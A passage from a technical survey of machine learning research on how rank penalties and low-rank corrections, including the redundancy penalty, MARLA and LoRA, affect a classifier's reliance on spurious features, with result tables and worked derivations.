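| ERM | 70.4 | 85.2 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Nuclear norm, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 71.5 | 83.7 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| Nuclear norm, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 72.2 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 80.0 |
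| DiWA | 71.3 | 88.3 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| ProjectionNet, first two projections | 72.3 | 81.0 | 52.3 | 78.0 |

This comparison includes an ERM model trained by the same group, and the stronger penalty beats it on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The average gain is 1.1 points, somewhat below the 1.5 that Shi and colleagues found on the same datasets against baseline scores taken from other work. This comparison is better evidence than theirs that a nuclear norm penalty can help with new domains.

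With the weaker penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$, which is the default value of Shi and colleagues, accuracy on one VLCS domain dropped to 13.9%, compared with 81.4% for ERM. The penalty was probably not so strong that it removed useful features, because one ten times stronger did well. On one Terra Incognita location, both strengths gave the same accuracy, 21.77%, as would happen if both models assigned every image to the same class. These results look like failed training runs. On the other three locations, the stronger penalty beat ERM by an average of 6.6 points, so the failed run may make its average benefit look smaller than it is.

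Zhong and colleagues regard the need to tune $\lambda$ as the method's fundamental limitation, since each value requires another training run. The best value in their setup, 0.1, is three times the largest value Shi and colleagues tried. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned on the new domain, more restricted features did well with little target data, while more diverse features did better with a lot.

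### A retest under a shared protocol

In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) compared a new data augmentation method with baselines that included ElRep. They gave every method the same fixed image features and trained only a small network on top, with 64 hidden units and no weight decay. Their ordinary baseline, cross-entropy training with equal weight on each class, is close to ERM. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three seeds. MetaShift is a dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors.

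| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.1 ± 2.7 | 51.7 ± 4.3 | 43.5 ± 7.4 |
| ElRep | 36.4 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 2.9 | 43.3 ± 7.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 60.5 ± 8.9 | 55.9 ± 3.2 | 56.7 ± 4.2 |
| Rank2Replace | 63.1 ± 0.6 | 60.9 ± 1.2 | 68.8 ± 1.8 |

ElRep made no measurable difference on any of the three datasets. If its gain on CelebA came from correcting class imbalance, that would fit this result, because the baseline already corrects for imbalance. The batch size of 256 also exceeds the number of features, 64, as the theorem requires. The DomainBed experiments did not meet this condition. Invariant risk minimisation did better, using environment labels inferred by a vision-language model.

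The retest may have used penalties too weak to matter. Feng and colleagues searched the same range of strengths as Wen and colleagues but divided both norms by the batch size. At the usual initial scale, their hidden features have an average squared value of about 0.5 after normalisation and a ReLU, so the two penalties together add less than 0.01 to the loss even at the strongest settings. Because the image features were fixed, the penalties also couldn't change how the main network represents birds and backgrounds. The retest shows that ElRep's published settings don't carry over to a small network on fixed features, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a stronger penalty or from training the whole network.

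## When low rank favours the spurious feature

Park and colleagues use a rank penalty for the opposite purpose from Shi and colleagues. They want a model that relies on the spurious feature as heavily as possible because they use its mistakes to identify bias-conflicting training examples. Their penalty has this effect even on data where only the invariant feature always predicts the label.

### Effective rank and the strength of the correlation

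One of their datasets is a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit from 0 to 9 has a usual background colour. The labels are correct, unlike in the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, so the digit's shape is the better predictor. Another dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and the type of image corruption (blur, noise and so on) correlates with the label. The *bias ratio* is the share of training images in which the spurious feature matches the label. With ten classes, a bias ratio of 10% means no correlation.

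| Bias ratio in training | Colored MNIST, unbiased test accuracy | Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 78.7% |
| 95% | 88.3% | 46.2% |
| 98% | 68.1% | 34.2% |
| 99% | 36.2% | 26.8% |
| 99.5% | 13.6% | 20.9% |

Park and colleagues found that the effective rank of the features before the final layer fell as the bias ratio rose in a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Relative to the largest singular value, the next few stayed about the same, while the many smaller ones shrank faster.

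Effective rank can fall without any change in the network, because it also depends on the images used to measure it. The toy network from the beginning describes a bird by ±2 and a background by ±1. With the same weights, its effective rank is 0.64 on a balanced set of images but 0.43 on the 20 images of which 19 have the matching background. This could explain part of the measured fall if the images used for the measurement share the training correlation.

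The nuclear norm doesn't show the same pattern. Divided by the number of features, it was 2.47 for the unbiased Colored MNIST model and 2.59 at a bias ratio of 99%. The experiments in which Park and colleagues impose low rank are therefore more informative than these measurements.

### A penalty that makes features redundant

For a batch of images, let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between features $i$ and $j$, and let $d$ be the number of features. Park and colleagues add $\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\ell_{\text{reg}}$ to the usual loss, with

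$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The term is zero when all features are uncorrelated and reaches its minimum, $-d(d-1)$, when every feature is a copy of every other, up to sign and scale. It doesn't use the labels.

To see how it relates to rank, let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $C$. These are the squared singular values of the feature matrix after centring each column and scaling it to length 1. They add up to $d$, and

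$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = d - \sum_k \mu_k^2,$$

so the penalty rewards concentrating the variation in a single direction. Unlike the nuclear norm, it doesn't change when the features shrink.

This penalty would have no effect in the setting of Shi and colleagues' theorem. Training there can only rescale each feature, which leaves the squared correlations unchanged, so $\ell_{\text{reg}}$ is the same for any set of nonzero weights. The penalty has an effect only when the network can mix features, which the theorem excludes.

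At a bias ratio of 95%, increasing $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ sharply reduced accuracy on bias-conflicting images in both datasets, while accuracy on bias-aligned images largely held up. Accuracy on Waterbirds also fell most for birds on the wrong background. Even with a weaker correlation, a bias ratio of 60% on Colored MNIST, the penalty cut accuracy on conflicting images from 97.8% to 38.2%, but on aligned images only from 99.5% to 96.3%.

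In the 60% experiment, the penalty was strong enough to spoil the fit. Weighted in the training proportions, those figures give an average accuracy of 98.8% without the penalty and 73.0% with it, so anyone who tuned the penalty on ordinary validation data would have rejected it. The same check would not have revealed the harm in another of Park and colleagues' tests, which involved detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. There, the hospital source matches the label in 90% of training images. The penalty raised accuracy on aligned images from 95.2% to 96.6% and lowered it on conflicting images from 29.8% to 17.1%, but the average, weighted 90 to 10, is 88.6% for both models.

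#### Two spurious colours

Multi-Color MNIST gives each digit two background colours. The left one matches the label in 99% of training images and the right one in 95%.

| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 96.6% | 41.6% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 29.3% | 8.7% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 7.6% | 6.1% |
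| Average | | 58.4% | 39.1% |

The penalised model relied on the right colour far more than ERM did, even though the right colour was the weakest predictor of the three. If a rank limit kept only the most predictive feature, the model would have followed the digit, which always matches the label, or failing that, the left colour alone. Park and colleagues conclude that the penalty *entangles* features, meaning it blends them into shared directions instead of selecting among them.

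Their reconstruction experiment supports this. They trained a second network to redraw each image from the first network's features. Without the penalty, the second network could recover both digit and colour. With the penalty, the redrawn digit was blurred and was often the one that usually has that colour.

### Finding and upweighting the exceptions

Park and colleagues then use the biased model to train a better one. They collect the training examples that the biased model gets wrong, call this set $E$, and train a second model with extra weight on those examples:

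$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y).$$

An ordinary ERM model is a poor detector of bias-conflicting images because it memorises many of them and so classifies them correctly. On Colored MNIST with a 95% bias ratio, it misclassifies only 20% of the bias-conflicting images. The penalised model misclassifies 96% of them, and 99% of its errors are bias-conflicting. Detection is harder on Waterbirds, where the reported rates imply that the penalised model flags about 241 images and finds 132 of the 240 birds on the wrong background, compared with 28 for ERM. *Just Train Twice*, an earlier method that also upweights a first model's errors, finds 117.

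On Multi-Color MNIST, upweighting by a factor of 50 raised average accuracy from 58.4% with ERM to 73.6%. Accuracy remained low, at 18.3%, on images where both colours conflict.

The method also works with *self-supervised* encoders, which learn features from unlabelled images. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting faces for two tasks: recognising gender when age is the spurious feature (UTKFace), and recognising heavy makeup when gender is the spurious feature (CelebA).

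| Training | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.4% | 46.9% |
| SimCLR with the redundancy penalty | 26.6% | 43.9% |
| Upweighting SimCLR's own errors | 53.0% | 50.1% |
| Upweighting errors of a nuclear-norm model | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| Upweighting errors of a redundancy-penalty model | 59.5% | 58.4% |

Park and colleagues chose settings partly by accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic. The fourth row is directly relevant to ERM-NU because it tests a nuclear norm penalty. The model trained with this penalty was barely more useful as a detector than plain SimCLR, which suggests that the penalty amplifies the bias much less than the redundancy penalty does.

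Factors other than low rank also matter. Park and colleagues report that forcing SimCLR's features to be uncorrelated, the opposite of what their penalty does, didn't remove the bias.

### Why the spurious feature survives

A colour can be a weaker predictor than a digit's shape and still be the better choice for a model with few features, because recognising the shape means combining many weak cues. Suppose there are 25 cues that each match the label 75% of the time, and one colour that matches it 95% of the time. All are independent given a two-class label, and each has its own coordinate. The best linear classifiers under different rank bounds are then:

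| Rank bound | Features used | Accuracy, colour matches | Accuracy, colour conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | Colour and 4 cues | 99.6% | 31.6% |
| 10 | Colour and 9 cues | 99.0% | 83.4% |
| 26 | Colour and 25 cues | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Together, the 25 invariant cues predict the label correctly 99.7% of the time, more often than the colour does. Tightening the bound still removes the cues and keeps the colour, much as in the experiments of Park and colleagues. The hypothesis behind ERM-NU therefore has to hold for each feature separately, rather than only for the cues combined.

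#### Simplicity bias

Networks can rely on the easier feature even without a rank limit. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this *simplicity bias* on constructed images that combine a simple feature with a complex one, such as an MNIST digit joined to a CIFAR photograph. The networks used only the simple feature, although both features predicted the label.

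Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, express the idea in terms of rank. Let $P$ project an input onto a few directions and $P_\perp$ onto all the others. A model has low-dimensional simplicity bias if

$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1)$$

for any two inputs, and if another model could still classify accurately from $P_\perp x$ alone. The first condition means that the model ignores everything outside the few directions, and the second means that it ignores something useful.

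The theorem covers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer that starts from small outputs. The input features are independent given the label. Only one of them, $x_1$, separates the classes with a single threshold, although at least one of the others can separate them with a more complicated rule. For instance, $x_1 = \gamma y$ needs one threshold, whereas a feature that is ±1 for one class and 0 for the other needs two. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network uses only $x_1$, however many other features there are.

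This theorem assumes that the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, so it doesn't cover a background that is right 95% of the time. When two features always agree, sparsity alone doesn't determine which one the network uses, but the theorem shows that it uses the simpler one, whether or not that feature is invariant. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* similarly proves that its linear shortcut dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

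Morwani and colleagues also tested small networks on top of fixed ResNet-50 features. On Waterbirds, a network with 91.9% accuracy depended on about 3 of the 2,048 directions. When they replaced the other 2,045 with those of a random second bird, accuracy on the first bird's label was still 91.5%. The prediction matched the second bird's label 62.5% of the time, close to the 65% expected by chance from the class frequencies. These results show that a network trained without any rank penalty can depend on very few directions, but not whether the three directions encode the bird or the background.

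As a remedy, Morwani and colleagues propose using more directions. They train a second network with the first one's directions removed, then average the two. On Waterbirds, the two networks made more varied mistakes than two trained independently, and the average was more robust to random noise in the features. They didn't test the average on a shift in the backgrounds.

#### Depth as a rank penalty

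Deep networks tend toward low rank even without an explicit penalty. Morwani and colleagues credit Huh and colleagues (2021) with observing low-rank features on synthetic data, both before and after training. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, explains part of this through weight decay. The *representation cost* of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute it. For a linear network with $L$ layers that computes $x \mapsto Ax$, it is

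$$R = L\sum_k \sigma_k(A)^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, $R$ is twice the nuclear norm of $A$, and as $L$ grows, $R/L$ approaches the rank of $A$. If each layer can only rescale individual coordinates, the same formula holds with the absolute values of the weights in place of the singular values.

The failure of weight decay in the theorem by Shi and colleagues depends on freezing the final layer. Their model fixes the final weights $a_j$ at one. If these weights can also change, feature $j$ has a total weight of $v_j = a_jw_j$. The smallest value of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a_j^2 + w_j^2)$ for a given $v_j$ is $\lambda|v_j|$, so weight decay on both layers becomes a penalty on $|v_j|$. In the example with 100 invariant features and $\gamma = 0.4$, that penalty excluded every spurious feature over a very wide range of $\lambda$.

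Jacot proves that for very deep nonlinear networks, the best fit under weight decay is approximately rank one, even when the true function has higher rank. A network can project any finite training set onto a line without any points overlapping, then assign the right output to each point. More data makes this harder, and Jacot argues that networks of intermediate depth can recover the true rank. As in the linear case, rank alone doesn't determine which feature the network uses.

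### The tunnel effect

Other work finds that falling rank can hurt transfer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and then fitted a *linear probe*, a separate linear classifier, to each layer's features. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probes reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 7. The researchers call the remaining layers the *tunnel*. These layers added little accuracy and compressed the features until their rank was close to the number of classes.

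They next fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell inside the tunnel along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* that the effect isn't universal. They fitted 8,604 probes to 64 networks and, on new datasets, compared accuracy just before the output with accuracy at the best layer. The features just before the output retained less than 80% of the best accuracy in 39 networks and at least 95% in 4. More training classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation all weakened the tunnel. With augmentation, the average share retained rose from 64% to 78%. Among widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, only the ResNet-50 had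 a tunnel, and this is the network Shi and colleagues fine-tuned.

These experiments test a new classifier trained on labelled examples of new classes, so they don't measure correlation shift. The two kinds of test can favour opposite features. A network that discards the background becomes more reliable on Waterbirds, but a probe trained on that network's features to recognise lakes and forests would do worse. The tunnel effect shows that compression can destroy information a later classifier might need, but it isn't evidence that low rank increases reliance on spurious features.

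*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) addresses the question more directly by comparing networks trained on data with and without a spurious correlation. It finds that early layers contribute to the damage mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the invariant one. Park and Shi apply their penalties to deep features, where forgetting is the larger problem. The paper also finds that the damage occurs throughout the network, and it recommends tailoring remedies to the dataset and architecture.

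### Large learning rates

Compression and robustness can also improve together. Barsbey and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, and found that larger values improved both. Their main measure of compressibility is *prunability*, the share of test accuracy that remains after deleting neurons, averaged over deletion levels from 10% to 90%. It does not measure matrix rank. The table gives the lowest and highest values across learning rates for a ResNet-18. In MNIST-CIFAR, the photograph is the invariant feature and the digit is the spurious one. In Double MNIST, a dim digit determines the label, and a brighter digit beside it is the spurious feature.

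| Dataset | Unbiased test accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.2–47.8% | 0.27–0.80 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 |
| Double MNIST | 85.4–95.6% | 0.29–0.71 |

Barsbey and colleagues explain the robustness through the loss. Networks learn the easy spurious feature first, whatever the learning rate. Large steps then make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on bias-conflicting examples. Suppose these make up 2.5% of the data and every example has a score of size $k$, with the wrong sign on the conflicting ones. Their share of the total logistic loss is

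$$\frac{0.025\,\ln(1+e^{k})}{0.025\,\ln(1+e^{k}) + 0.975\,\ln(1+e^{-k})},$$

which is 10% at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. The rare examples come to dominate training, much as if someone had upweighted them. Across datasets, the largest share of the loss that they reached during training correlated strongly with unbiased test accuracy.

If this explanation is right, compressibility accompanies the robustness but doesn't cause it. At intermediate learning rates, accuracy and prunability had already improved while activations were not yet sparser, so sparse activations can't be the cause. The result therefore doesn't support a rank penalty, though it does show that a compressed network need not rely on spurious features. Experiments on rank penalties should tune the baseline's learning rate, since this alone changed accuracy by 23 points on Colored MNIST.

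### Comparing the two findings

Park and Shi reach opposite conclusions from experiments that differ in several ways at once.

| | Shi and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nuclear norm, which also shrinks features | Redundancy, which ignores scale |
| Aim when tuning | Accuracy on held-out training data | Finding bias-conflicting examples |
| Starting weights | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Small network on coloured digits; pretrained ResNets on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds |
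| Spurious feature matches label | 70% in the simulation, not controlled in the benchmarks | 60% to 99% |
| Test | New styles, cameras and photo collections | Same kinds of image, without the training correlation |

The form and strength of the penalty are the most likely explanation for the conflicting results. On Waterbirds, Wen and colleagues found that a nuclear norm penalty was associated with higher worst-group accuracy, although against a borrowed baseline. The redundancy penalty lowered accuracy on the same kind of shift, so the type of test can't account for the difference. A network can lower the nuclear norm just by shrinking its features, but it can lower the redundancy penalty only by merging them. To isolate the penalty's effect, one could train the same network with each penalty on Colored MNIST at a 95% bias ratio, tune both to the same effective rank, and compare accuracy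 on conflicting images. A Frobenius penalty would control for shrinkage.

Pretraining might help by making the invariant feature easier to use. It can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and still saw the damage. Training with each penalty from both random and pretrained weights on the same data would measure how much pretraining helps.

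The strength of the spurious correlation also matters less than it first appears, since the redundancy penalty did great harm at a bias ratio of only 60%. But 60% is still a strong cue when chance is 10%, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70% in Shi's two-class simulation. A sweep over bias ratios at a fixed penalty strength would settle this, but it wouldn't test the effect of how easy each feature is to learn. Double MNIST could test that separately, because changing the relative brightness of the two digits makes either one easier to read without changing how often it predicts the label. If low rank favours the easier feature, the penalty should hurt when the spurious digit is brighter and help when the invariant one is.

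The difference in tests could explain why Shi found gains on benchmarks while Park found losses. A penalty might reduce overfitting to the training styles but increase reliance on a spurious feature, and a test on new styles would measure only the first effect. To check this directly, one could train a model on PACS photographs and cartoons, with most dogs as photographs and most horses as cartoons, then test it on both the reversed pairing and sketches.

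## Low-rank corrections to an already trained classifier

The penalties discussed so far limit the features of a whole network while it trains. Another approach leaves the trained ERM model unchanged and limits only a correction added afterwards. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, *MARLA* (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation). The first version of the paper, *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (Gourabathina, 2026), called it LEIA. Like last-layer retraining, MARLA keeps the network's features fixed, but its correction can use only a few directions in feature space, which it finds without group labels.

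### How MARLA works

MARLA needs some training data that the ERM model has not seen, so Gourabathina and colleagues train the model on 80% of the data and hold out the rest. For a held-out example $x_i$, let $z_i$ be its feature vector, $f(x_i)$ its *logits* (the class scores before normalisation into probabilities) and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to the true label. The example receives the weight

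$$\mu_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma(1-p_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma(1-p_j))}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour examples the model gets wrong. At $\gamma = 7.5$, one of the values tried on Waterbirds, an example with $p_i = 0.1$ counts about 790 times as much as one with $p_i = 0.99$.

The next step is to compute the weighted mean $\bar z = \sum_i \mu_i z_i$ and the weighted covariance

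$$\Sigma_w = \sum_i \mu_i\,(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top.$$

The top $k$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$ are the directions along which the weighted examples vary most. They form the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and the corrected logits are

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Only $A$ is trainable. It has one row per direction and one column per class, and it starts at zero, so the model initially makes the same predictions as before. Training minimises the weighted loss $\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(f_{\text{new}}(x_i), y_i)$ on the held-out examples. With 2,048 features, two classes and $k = 16$, $A$ has 32 entries, while the full final layer has 4,096 weights.

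A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the bird $x_1$ and the background $x_2$ are each ±1 and agree in 95% of images, the label equals $x_1$, and the trained model's score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, so its prediction follows the background when the two conflict. The model gives the true label a probability of 0.95 on matching images and 0.27 on conflicting ones, so at $\gamma = 7.5$ the conflicting images receive 90% of the total weight. The leading direction of $\Sigma_w$ is then $(1,-1)$, and the correction has the form $c(x_1 - x_2)$. It is zero on matching images, so their scores don't change, and any $c > 1/2$ makes the model classify every conflicting image correctly.

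Ordinary principal component analysis weights all examples equally, and its leading direction is $(1,1)$, as in the earlier example of principal component regression. A correction along this direction cannot fix the prediction for any conflicting image. MARLA with $k = 1$ gives the same direction if $\gamma$ is below about 4.3, because the conflicting images then carry less than half of the weight.

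The matrix $A^\top V_k^\top$ has one row per class, so for two classes its rank is at most 2, whatever $k$ is. The same is true of an unrestricted change to the final layer. The choice of $k$ instead limits the subspace that contains the correction, and MARLA fixes this subspace before it fits $A$. As noted earlier, a rank limit restricts a linear two-class classifier only if the directions are fixed in advance.

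### Comparison with an unrestricted update

To test the restriction, Gourabathina and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole final layer. The table shows results on Waterbirds and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which some abnormalities are rare. No method used group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CheXpert, worst group | CheXpert, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
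| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 84.1 | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 88.6 |
| Full-rank update | 82.0 ± 4.5 | 92.0 | 56.4 ± 9.1 | 79.1 |
| MARLA | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 93.7 | 75.3 ± 0.4 | 79.6 |

The full-rank update accounts for 12.9 of the 21.0 points that MARLA gains over ERM on Waterbirds, and restricting the update to low rank adds the other 8.1. The restriction also makes results much more consistent between runs. Gourabathina and colleagues report that it also helps on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

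Memorisation is a likely reason. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images, and only about 11 of them show waterbirds on land. With 2,048 features, an unrestricted final layer can generally fit all 959 images, including those 11, without learning a rule that works on new images. A correction confined to 32 directions or fewer has much less capacity to memorise them.

The CheXpert gain probably has little to do with spurious features. Retraining the final layer with balanced classes and no rank limit gave 74.6% in the worst group and 79.3% on average, almost the same as MARLA. On Waterbirds, class balancing reached only 76.3%, so the evidence for MARLA's choice of directions is stronger there.

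### The choice of directions

Gourabathina and colleagues then kept $k$ and the training procedure the same and changed only the directions. GRACE and MIMIC-IV are sets of hospital records, with groups defined by age and sex or by race and gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Directions | Waterbirds | CivilComments | GRACE | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted covariance (MARLA) | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 71.6 ± 0.7 | 94.2 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 2.0 |
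| Ordinary principal components | 76.6 ± 6.9 | 54.2 ± 9.5 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 76.9 ± 0.5 |
| Random | 64.7 ± 8.7 | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 91.1 ± 1.0 | 77.0 ± 0.5 |

On Waterbirds, both alternatives did worse than the full-rank update (82.0%), and random directions did no better than ERM, so restricting a correction to the wrong subspace can be worse than not restricting it. The differences were smaller on the hospital records, about 3 points on GRACE and just over 1 point on MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV differences are within the variation between runs.

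#### A synthetic test

A synthetic experiment varied the number of failing subgroups, $K$. In the majority group of 1,000 examples, one feature predicts the label. Each of the $K$ minority groups has 150 examples and its own predictive feature, and the remaining features are noise. The researchers trained the base model only on the majority group, so it did no better than chance on the minorities.

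With one minority group, a correction with $k = 1$ raised worst-group accuracy from about 50% to about 80%, and adding more directions did not raise it further. With four or eight groups, accuracy rose until $k$ reached 4 or 8, respectively, then levelled off. The same number of ordinary principal components gave little or no improvement.

The design makes ordinary principal components look especially poor. With one minority group, the overall variance is about 0.95 for the majority's feature, 0.22 for each of the 15 noise features and 0.13 for the minority's feature. Principal components are ordered by variance, so the useful direction comes last of 17.

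In a two-class linear model, any correction adds a single weight vector, so one direction along that vector would work as well as all $K$. The result therefore doesn't mean that fixing $K$ groups inherently takes $K$ directions. MARLA needs $K$ because it ranks directions by weighted variance rather than by how they relate to the label.

#### When the weighting finds the right subspace

Gourabathina and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for finding the right subspace. Suppose the failing examples differ from the rest along $k$ directions. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest weighted variance that they add along any of these directions, and let $E$ be the part of the covariance that is neither this signal nor uniform noise. If $\|E\| \le \Delta/2$, the largest angle $\theta$ between the estimated subspace and the true one satisfies

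$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\Delta}.$$

The method therefore works if the failing examples get enough weight and the signal they share is stronger than other variation. The first condition seems to hold on Waterbirds, where the group with the highest ERM error received 12.7 times the weight its size alone would give it.

*Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025) uses projection for a different step, finding the minority examples. It removes the directions that a text encoder associates with the classes, trains a deliberately biased classifier on what remains, and uses that classifier to infer the groups.

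### Where other methods did better

The next table compares MARLA with the strongest alternative that Gourabathina and colleagues list under the same rules about group labels. The scores are worst-group accuracies, some taken from the alternatives' own papers. In the last two columns, researchers could use group labels to choose settings but not to train.

| Dataset | MARLA, no group labels | Best alternative | MARLA, tuned with group labels | Best alternative |
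|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.1 | 91.0 (DPE) | 90.7 | 90.4 (AFR) |
| CelebA | 82.8 | 81.9 (DPE) | 85.0 | 89.4 (GIC) |
| CivilComments | 71.6 | 69.9 (DPE) | 72.9 | 72.5 (GIC) |
| MultiNLI | 69.7 | 69.3 (DPE) | 69.6 | 73.4 (AFR) |
| CheXpert | 75.3 | 75.8 (last-layer retraining) | 75.2 | 74.0 (class balancing) |

DPE replaces the final layer with an ensemble of classifiers that compare an image with learned prototypes. GIC infers groups by comparing two datasets with different group proportions. AFR gives more weight to examples that the ERM model handles poorly and retrains the whole last layer, so it is close to MARLA without the low-rank restriction. AFR matches MARLA on Waterbirds and beats it by 3.8 points on MultiNLI, where MARLA is level with ERM (69.5%). The restriction seems most useful when there are no group labels for tuning.

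When group labels are available for fitting the last layer, the ordinary last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues beats MARLA on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which researchers know only one relevant attribute, such as race. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of the nine comparisons, but trailed in both on CheXpert and in one of the three on CivilComments.

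The results on GRACE, where the task is to predict death in hospital, are hard to interpret. ERM scores 93.3% in the worst group but detects only 2.3% of deaths, because few patients die and the groups don't separate those who died from those who survived. MARLA detects 78.1% of deaths and correctly clears 91.3% of survivors. Balanced accuracy, the mean of these two rates, should be 84.7%, but the paper lists 77.1%. For the other methods, the listed balanced accuracy matches the mean.

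### Limitations of MARLA

Gourabathina and colleagues state that, for the correction to work, the failures must appear in the held-out data and be concentrated in a few directions. In the example with the bird and the background, if the held-out set has no conflicting images, the leading direction is $(1,1)$ at every $\gamma$, and no weighting can reveal the problem. The correction also can't use a feature that the network never learned or encodes poorly. The gain over ERM on Waterbirds fell from 21.0 points with a ResNet-50 to 10.4 with a ResNet-101 and 9.3 with a ResNet-152.

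A low probability for the true label can also have other causes, such as a wrong label, poisoned data or a badly calibrated model. Making the probabilities uniformly sharper or flatter before computing the weights changed worst-group accuracy by at most 3.7 points. This experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong labels, which could do more harm.

When $\gamma$ is large, a few extreme examples can dominate the covariance, although Gourabathina and colleagues argue that they can't because $1-p_i$ never exceeds 1. They searched values of $\gamma$ up to 1,000 on MultiNLI and 5,000 on CivilComments. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$, an example with $p_i = 0.01$ gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with $p_i = 0.02$. The directions can then be determined by the examples that the model gets most confidently wrong, which are also the most likely to be mislabelled. A covariance that depends on only a few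 examples has substantial variance in only a few directions. This could partly explain why the weighted variance is so concentrated on most of the datasets, a concentration that Gourabathina and colleagues offer as a reason for the method's success.

### LoRA and spurious tokens

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

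$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, so the update has rank at most $r$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

Unlike MARLA, LoRA learns its directions by gradient descent on the fine-tuning data, so they can reflect any spurious correlations in that data. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) points out that LoRA does not ensure that these directions capture task-relevant information. Even a rank-one update can encode a spurious cue that needs only one direction.

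In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class and fine-tuned language models at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. In one test, they trained a rank-64 model with a single date as the spurious cue for negative or positive film reviews, then inserted that date into all 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned more than 97% of them to the class associated with the date, so a higher rank alone does not protect against spurious cues.

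#### Heavy and light insertion

The main experiments insert tokens into half of the training texts of one class. In the heavy version, the inserted tokens amount to 10% of each text's original length. The table shows the gap in points between balanced accuracy on test texts with tokens inserted in the same way and balanced accuracy on clean texts, with positive values meaning higher accuracy on the texts with tokens. A larger gap suggests that the model relies more on the tokens. IMDB is the set of film reviews, and CommonSenseQA consists of questions with five possible answers.

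| Dataset and model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Arctic (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| IMDB, OpenELM (3 billion) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDB, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CommonSenseQA, Arctic (22 million) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CommonSenseQA, OpenELM (3 billion) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
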